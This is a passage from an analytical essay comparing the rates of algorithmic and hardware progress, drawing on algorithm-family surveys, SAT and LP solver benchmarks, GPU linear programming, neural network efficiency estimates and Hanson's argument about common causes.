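Sherry and Thompson calculated rates for 110 families, leaving out three whose early and late algorithms had formulas too different to compare. Just under half showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The rest were in between, and their standing against hardware depended on the problem size:

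| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family, yearly improvement | Log ratio, SPECInt | Log ratio if hardware doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Sherry and Thompson did not compute the log ratios, which follow from the medians and the hardware rates. The median family overtakes hardware only at n = 1.06 trillion. The earlier draft sorted the algorithms into 128 families and gave almost the same results, with identical medians, so the results depend little on the exact grouping.

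The measured improvement depends heavily on problem size. Going from n steps to log n improves nearest-neighbour search about 15-fold at n = 100 and about 4 million-fold at n = 100 million. Algorithmic gains in machine learning also depend on scale. No choice of n is neutral, because a billion items is plausible for sorting but unrealistic for most scheduling problems. The survey measures a matrix by its number of entries, so n = 1 million means a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. The median log ratio at a million or a billion is close to Grace's range of 0.5 to 1, but a different n would have put it well outside that range.

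The 14% hardly depends on n or t. Most of these families began with an exponential algorithm and ended with a polynomial one. At n = 1,000 or more, that gain is so large that spreading it over eighty years still leaves thousands of percent a year. One example is matrix chain multiplication, the problem of finding the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations. Checking every order takes exponential time. According to *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021), Godbole published an n³ method in 1973, and Hu and Shing found an n log n method in the early 1980s.

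But nobody ever ran the exponential method on a million items. The first algorithm in a family is often brute force, so a rate above 1,000% means that an infeasible problem became feasible, not that anyone's program got that much faster each year. Speedups on MIP problems that old solvers never finished are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Algorithms improved in rare, large jumps, whereas hardware improved smoothly. In an average year, a family whose best algorithm took n² steps had a 0.5% chance of gaining one that took n steps. Improvements also became rarer. In the 1970s researchers found the first algorithms for 23 new families and improved 34% of the families already known, and both figures fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggested that some algorithms were already optimal, that the easy discoveries had already been made, or that researchers had moved on to approximate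 methods.

### Constant factors

Asymptotic complexity ignores constants, which would distort the results if better algorithms usually had larger ones. A method that takes 1,000n steps is slower than one that takes n² steps until n reaches 1,000. Only 11% of the papers reported full step counts, so Sherry and Thompson reconstructed them from pseudocode, the informal outlines in which researchers publish algorithms. Counting sort, for instance, loops over the input four times, so it takes 4n steps. Sherry and Thompson could reconstruct the counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and the improvements were nearly identical with and without constants.

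The main exception is matrix multiplication, where the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors have the best asymptotic complexity but constants so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation. They acknowledged that the missing 35% of families may include more such cases, because complicated algorithms are harder to count and more likely to have large constants.

The number of steps in pseudocode also differs from running time. O'Reilly's *Column 8*, an extract from Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls*, gives running times for the maximum subarray problem with 100,000 numbers. The first program takes fifteen days and the last takes five milliseconds, a speedup of about 260 million. The ratio of their complexities, n², is 10 billion, partly because it ignores that the brute-force method performs its innermost step only about n³/6 times. An error of about 40-fold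 hardly matters next to a gain of eight orders of magnitude, but it would matter a lot for a family whose complexity fell from n² to n^1.9, a gain of only about fourfold at n = 1 million.

### Where the survey and the solvers disagree

Sherry and Thompson set the improvement to zero whenever a family moved from one exponential or factorial algorithm to another, because such improvements make no practical difference at the chosen problem size. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps instead of 2²ⁿ is better by a factor of 2ⁿ, but at n = 1 billion no computer will ever finish running either.

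That is sensible for a billion items but wrong for 50. At n = 50, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need 40 trillion years for 2²ⁿ steps and 13 days for 2ⁿ. People who work on exponential problems usually deal with inputs of about this size, where a better exponential algorithm lets them solve problems they otherwise couldn't.

The worst case is also a poor guide to how large those sizes are. Sherry and Thompson remark that exponential growth often makes problems of size 100 infeasible, citing the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Every known exact algorithm for it takes exponential time or longer, so the family scores zero. Yet researchers have solved an instance with 85,900 stops exactly. According to Li and colleagues, this took 136 CPU-years and some analysis tailored to that instance. The yearly rates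 don't reflect the decades of work that made it possible.

Liu found that for 22 of the 113 families, both the best known algorithm and the theoretical limit are exponential. Under the zero rule, these families show no progress however much faster their programs have become, and they make up a large share of the "just under half" with little or no improvement. SAT and MIP aren't in Liu's list of the families, but the rule would give them zero too, despite Grace's yearly gains for SAT and a measured speedup of about 50-fold for MIP since 2001.

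The survey also includes LP, for which worst-case analysis is misleading in a different way. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs that force the simplex method to take exponentially many steps. By the survey's standard, the breakthrough was the polynomial ellipsoid method of 1979, even though it failed in practice. The 43,500-fold speedup that Bixby measured with the primal simplex method wouldn't count, because the method's worst case never changed. Roughgarden calls the simplex method perhaps the most famous failure of worst-case analysis. The theory did prove useful in 1984, when interior-point methods (the barrier methods in LP solvers) turned out to be both polynomial in the worst case and competitive in practice.

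So an improvement rate of zero in the survey is not evidence that practical progress stopped. The positive rates are more trustworthy, at least where the constant factors are modest, because a lower worst-case bound holds for every input and doesn't depend on a choice of test problems.

### Optimality, memory, approximation and parallel machines

Liu's thesis, written under Thompson's supervision, tested whether progress had slowed because there was little left to gain. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm for a problem can beat a certain complexity. For example, a list of n items has n! possible orders and each comparison has two outcomes, so a comparison sort needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons to tell the orders apart, which grows as n log n. Merge sort matches this bound, so no comparison sort can improve on it asymptotically.

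Liu found that 64% of the families had matching bounds, and that another 15% were within a factor that grows more slowly than n. These limits are a good explanation for much of the decline in the share of families that improved, from about a third in the 1970s to 7% in the 2010s. But the 64% includes NP-hard problems, for which no polynomial algorithm exists unless P = NP. Their bounds match only in the sense that both are exponential. An algorithm that took 1.3ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ would leave such a problem in the same category, though at n = 100 it would be faster by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁸. Of the 82 families with polynomial bounds, 50 (61%) are optimal. Li and colleagues, who cite the thesis and a later working paper, put the overall share at around half. About 15% of the lower bounds rest on unproved conjectures.

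An algorithm that needed less memory but the same number of steps did not count as progress in the 2021 survey. Rome and colleagues studied memory use in 118 families, the original set with some ambiguous ones split up. They worked out the memory use of more than 800 algorithms, most of whose inventors had never analysed it, and counted only working memory beyond the input and output. Nearly 80% of the families had made no asymptotic progress since their first algorithm. Many had little room to improve, because 84% now need working memory at most proportional to the size of the input. Where memory use did fall, it improved faster than the speed of memory chips, which the researchers estimate has risen only 3% a year since 2000. Using less memory can also save time, because the program may then fit into the small, fast cache next to the processor.

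The survey also excludes approximation algorithms, which trade accuracy for speed. For the travelling salesman problem, an n³ approximation algorithm guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and it can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. Li and colleagues collected 332 approximation algorithms for the same 118 problems and compared the best of them with the best exact ones. Only about a fifth of the problems had benefited from approximation. They found no approximation algorithms for 60 problems, often because the answer is yes or no and can't be approximated. Another 30 had none that was both relevant and fully analysed.

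The gains were mostly either negligible or enormous. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems dropped to polynomial time, and the share of all problems solvable in linear time rose from 35% to 43%. Accepting larger errors rarely helped further. The exception was set cover, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element. It has a fast algorithm only if the user accepts an error that grows with the logarithm of the problem size. These figures cover only algorithms with a proven guarantee and leave out heuristics that usually work well but have no such guarantee, which practitioners use all the time.

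The survey also did not count speedups from spreading the same work over many processors. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones. Part of the slowdown after the 1970s may therefore reflect researchers' shift toward parallel algorithms. Li and colleagues put typical parallel speedups at a factor of 10 to 100 on a personal computer and around a million on a supercomputer. The total number of steps usually stays the same, and the speedup requires a machine with enough processors.

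## Dividing the credit when hardware and algorithms depend on each other

The speedup from a parallel algorithm comes from the algorithm and the machine together. The log ratio can't represent this speedup because it assumes that the total is a hardware factor times a separate algorithmic factor.

### Four running times

An invented example shows the problem. Someone times an old and a new method on an old and a new machine:

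| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| New method | 2,500 seconds | 10 seconds |

The total speedup is 1,000, and there are two correct ways to divide it, depending on which replacement comes first. If the owner replaces the machine first, hardware supplies a factor of 10 and the new method then supplies 100, for a log ratio of 2. If the owner replaces the method first, the method supplies a factor of 4 and the machine then supplies 250, for a log ratio of 0.25.

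The interaction is the factor in the combined speedup that appears only when the new machine runs the new method. Alone, the two upgrades speed up the work by factors of 10 and 4, which multiply to 40. Together they give a factor of 1,000, so the interaction is 1,000/40, or 25. If the interaction were 1, each upgrade would get the same credit whichever came first. It can be less than 1, for example when a bigger cache removes the same slowness that the new method was meant to avoid.

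One compromise is to average the logarithms of each factor over the two orders. Algorithms then get √(4 × 100) = 20 and hardware gets √(10 × 250) = 50, for a log ratio of 0.8. This splits the interaction equally, which is a convention that the four timings don't justify. Reporting all three factors (10, 4 and 25) loses less information.

Comparing old and new solvers only on a new machine counts the hardware gain first and credits the whole interaction to algorithms, which gives them a factor of 100 in the example. Bixby compared solvers this way, as did Koch and colleagues, so their algorithmic factors include whatever the newer programs gained from newer chips. Measuring the interaction also requires running the new program on the old machine, which is often the hardest of the four timings to get.

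### SAT solvers on a 1999 computer

Fichte and colleagues compared the contributions of hardware and algorithms to progress in SAT solving. They collected old computers from friends and colleagues and chose a Pentium III from 1999, the oldest on which modern solvers would run properly. Their new computer was a Xeon system from 2019. They gave each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 instances.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
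|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the three old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Average of the three new solvers | 94 | 191 |

The researchers compared a group of three new solvers on the old computer with a group of three old solvers on the new one. The new solvers solved 94 instances on average, and the old solvers solved 80. Each group solved 124 instances in total, counting those that at least one of its solvers solved.

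Starting from 53 instances, the new computer alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but both together added 138, so about half of the gain appeared only when the two were combined. By the any-of-three count, the new computer and the new solvers each added 37 instances alone, and combining them added another 37.

However, a count of solved instances can show an interaction between hardware and algorithms even when their speedups simply multiply. Suppose an instance must run 100 times faster to finish within 15 minutes, and the new computer and the new solver each make it 20 times faster. Neither upgrade is enough alone, but together they make it 400 times faster. The extra 70 instances therefore don't show that new solvers gained more speed from the new computer than old solvers did.

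The size of the hardware gain depends on the solver used to measure it. On the new computer, siege solved 56 more instances than on the old one, while Grasp solved only 3 more. MapleSat19 had won the 2019 SAT Race and was the best solver on the new computer, but on the old one it solved 29 fewer instances than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation and suspected, among other things, strong tuning for modern hardware. The result suggests such tuning but doesn't prove it, because a faster computer works like a longer time limit, and some solvers start slowly and overtake others later.

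Donald Knuth wrote both a classic backtracking SAT solver and one that learns a new constraint from each dead end, the approach that took over in the late 1990s. Comparing his programs avoids the effects of different programming styles. With preprocessing, the backtracking solver went from 4 solved instances on the old computer to 45 on the new one, and the learning solver went from 31 to 104. The new computer alone therefore added 41 instances, while the new method alone added 27. Without preprocessing, the new computer did not help the backtracking solver, which solved 6 instances on the old computer and 4 on the new one.

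The experiment probably understates the interaction because it left out two of the main advantages of newer machines, larger memories and extra cores. Fichte and colleagues limited every run to 512 megabytes of memory, typical of computers around 2002, and excluded parallel solvers because the old computer couldn't make use of them.

### A chess program and a new computer arrive together

Sometimes credit is hard to divide only because hardware and software change at once, as in the 2008 jump on the Swedish chess list. Grace found that the association had just moved some programs to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, had taken the lead.

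The Swedish list alone isn't enough to separate the effects of the new machine and the new program, but two other rating lists showed a large jump at about the same time without a change of hardware. The Swedish jump was roughly 120 points larger than theirs, which is also what the average program on the Swedish list gained. The two effects therefore seem to add up, with little interaction between them.

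Dividing the 120 points among the new computer's features was harder. Grace attributed most of them to the extra cores and the 64-bit system, and what remained was her low estimate for a doubling of speed. But extra cores help a program only if it was written to share work among them, so some of those "hardware" points depended on earlier software work.

### Linear programming on graphics processors

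Algorithms and hardware depend on each other more strongly in linear programming. A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of simple cores that do the same arithmetic on different numbers at once, while an ordinary processor (CPU) has a few powerful ones. The simplex method can make little use of a GPU because each step depends on the result of the one before. Barrier methods can use a GPU for part of their work.

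The primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) suits GPUs much better. It takes a great many cheap steps, each of which mostly multiplies the table of constraint coefficients by a list of numbers, and it never has to solve a system of equations. PDLP is a family of LP solvers based on PDHG. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, compared such solvers with Gurobi's barrier method on 383 LPs. These are average solution times without presolving:

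| Method | Processor | Moderate accuracy | High accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier (Gurobi) | CPU | 14.9 seconds | 16.5 seconds |
| PDLP, four threads | CPU | 34.6 seconds | 83.5 seconds |
| Newer PDHG variant | GPU | 8.6 seconds | 24.8 seconds |

On a CPU, PDLP was 2.3 times slower than barrier at moderate accuracy, so switching to it without changing the hardware would count as negative progress. A newer variant of PDLP on a GPU was 1.7 times faster than barrier on a CPU. But when Gurobi simplified the problems first, barrier was slightly faster at moderate accuracy and 3.6 times faster at high accuracy. The GPU was far more expensive than the CPU and had about 100 times its peak arithmetic speed.

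That comparison doesn't include the barrier method on a GPU. Touretzky, Luce and Torres Sanchez, in *Using GPUs to Solve LPs*, a Gurobi article, tested both PDHG and barrier on CPUs and GPUs. For a timetabling problem, the GPU improved PDHG by 63% and barrier by 50%. If those are reductions in running time, the speedups are 2.7 and 2.0, and the interaction is only 1.3. Compared with a faster CPU, the GPU improved barrier by just 7%. For a mining problem, barrier was the best method on every processor.

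In Gurobi's preliminary tests, PDHG beat the default settings on only 72 of 2,633 models. Touretzky and colleagues acknowledged that this collection is heavily biased towards problems that older methods can already solve. The examples in Grace's report had the opposite bias, as they tended to favour new methods.

GPUs do better in public benchmarks. *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* reports Mittelmann's 2025 results for 65 LPs, in which PDLP averaged 421 seconds on a CPU, while cuPDLPx, a version redesigned for GPUs, averaged 41. The commercial solver COPT improved only from 25 seconds on a CPU to 21 on a GPU. By January 2026, according to *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, two GPU solvers led the ranking, and COPT on a CPU took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as the leader, depending on the scoring method. But according to Mittelmann's own site, *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*,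 Gurobi, IBM and FICO have had their results removed, so several of the strongest CPU solvers are missing.

Problem size also matters. Rothberg (2026), in *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms*, timed Gurobi's methods on artificial but realistic models of increasing size. For production planning, ten times as many nonzero coefficients made the barrier steps take about 47 times as long and the PDHG steps about 11 times as long. Yet with PDHG on a modern GPU and barrier on a modern CPU, PDHG was faster on only two of six model types. Barrier was faster on one, and the two were nearly tied on the other three. PDHG's errors were typically 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as barrier's.

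Results from individual applications are just as mixed. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) reports solving an LP with 1.2 billion variables in 16 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 21 hours in an earlier CPU experiment. But in *gpuGEM* (2026), a GPU solver beat Gurobi on only three of ten biological models, and its advantage did not grow steadily with model size.

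Hardware also affects which algorithms people develop. Lu and Yang argue that decades of CPUs led researchers to favour methods with few steps, each involving complicated sequential work. *cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) describes a GPU solver that replaces a sequential search for the right step size with a fixed step size, partly because the search suits GPUs poorly. This change and several others made the solver 2.5 to 5 times faster than its predecessor on the same kind of GPU. Because the hardware stayed the same, this speedup counts as algorithmic progress, but designers working on CPUs would have had less reason to look for it.

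### Tuning the code to the chip

Lu and colleagues also rewrote their solver in C, which made it about 20% faster. The speedup came from fitting the program to the chip. The method and the machine stayed the same, so the gain is neither hardware progress nor, in the strict sense, algorithmic progress.

Charles Leiserson and colleagues made this point in 2020 with the multiplication of two large matrices. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, gives the version that MIT uses for teaching, with 4,096 rows and columns in each matrix:

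| Program | Running time |
|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 seconds |
| Java | 2,387 seconds |
| C | 1,156 seconds |
| C with reordered loops | 178 seconds |
| The same, with compiler optimisation | 55 seconds |

Every version performs the same 69 billion multiplications, but the last is 385 times faster than the first. Reordering the loops helps because the program then reads numbers in roughly the order memory stores them, so the next number is usually already in the cache. Even the last version reaches only 0.3% of the chip's peak speed, and the next step in the lesson is to spread the loops over several cores.

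Sherry and Thompson's method would show no progress here, because the number of steps still grows as n³. Comparing the old and new programs on one machine would show a 385-fold speedup and credit it to algorithms. This kind of tuning probably explains some of the gap between step counts and solver timings, though nobody has measured how much.

### Gains that grow with computation

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, cites Grace's report as evidence that hardware and algorithmic progress can be similar in scale. They estimated that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system fell 44-fold by 2019. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If hardware doubles every two years, the log ratio of algorithmic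 to hardware progress is 1.6 for image recognition and 3 for language models. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the language-model estimate may overstate the total gain about tenfold, because the most efficient models also tended to be the largest.

These estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Thompson and colleagues, tested that assumption by comparing the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 models, the saving from switching to early Transformers was a factor of 352.

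Altogether, the algorithmic changes could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation. For small training runs, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than would be expected from a decade of Moore's Law. The 3,360-fold figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and small errors in the LSTM's growth rate would change it considerably. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data.

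This is an interaction between algorithms and computation, although larger training budgets come from higher spending as well as better chips. Algorithms can also interact with one another. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested would have reduced the computation needed by a factor of 21.7 if their separate gains had multiplied, but together they reduced it by a factor of only 7.9.

Economists who model AI progress often multiply one number for algorithms by another for computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats that formula as misspecified because of these results. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough computation to use them.

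### Does better hardware cause better algorithms?

Even a perfect division of a speedup would not show what caused each part. The economist Robin Hanson raised this question on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after seeing a draft of Grace's report. Huge, tightly coordinated companies make hardware, while many small groups who copy one another make algorithms. He found it odd that two such different processes should produce gains at roughly the same rate, and he considered four common causes:

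- Digital technologies might improve quickly because they allow formal reasoning, but Hanson doubted this because many of them don't improve nearly as fast.
- Better software tools might speed up both fields, but descriptions of the fields don't give tools much weight.
- Better algorithms might drive progress in chips, but that wasn't the account he had heard.
- Better hardware might let researchers try more ideas for algorithms, some of which turn out to work. Hanson thought this fitted best.

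He later added another way for hardware to drive progress in algorithms. Researchers may already know of better algorithms that have too much overhead for small machines, and adopt them as machines get bigger.

Hanson argued that if hardware drives progress in algorithms, governments should subsidise hardware research rather than algorithm research, because the algorithms will follow a little later anyway. Progress in hardware for serial work, where one step follows another, had recently slowed, while progress in parallel hardware had not. He therefore predicted that serial algorithms would improve more slowly from then on, while parallel algorithms would keep up their pace.

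The rates of hardware and algorithmic improvement match less closely than they seemed to. The log ratios from Grace's report alone run from 0.1 to 2.3, and nearly half of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families hardly improved. Rates that vary this much give less reason to suppose a common cause than two matching rates would.

The evidence on the prediction is mixed. LP fits it well, because the standard algorithms almost stopped improving after 2004, around the time that processor clock speeds levelled off, and the main new method since then is a parallel one. SAT fits it less well, because sequential solvers kept improving. On the 2019 computer in Fichte and colleagues' experiment, the sequential solver MiniSat from 2008 left 22 of the 200 instances unsolved, while the sequential solver MapleSat19 left only 5. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, the slowdown began after the 1970s, decades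 before serial hardware slowed, and many of the algorithm families had little room left to improve.

Even if the prediction proved clearly correct, the cause would still be uncertain. Researchers may work on parallel algorithms because people now own parallel machines. The extra attention would then make parallel algorithms improve faster, even if better hardware did not help anyone discover them. Telling these explanations apart would require data on research effort, which Grace found too hard to collect.

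Hanson's later suggestion has better support, since the Transformer's advantage grows with the computation available. PDHG partly fits it too, because PDLP ran on CPUs in 2021, two years before the GPU version made it competitive. But PDHG also needed algorithmic improvements. Basic PDHG solved only 113 of 383 test problems to moderate accuracy within 100,000 steps. Researchers had raised that to 371 within the same limit before they moved the solver to GPUs.
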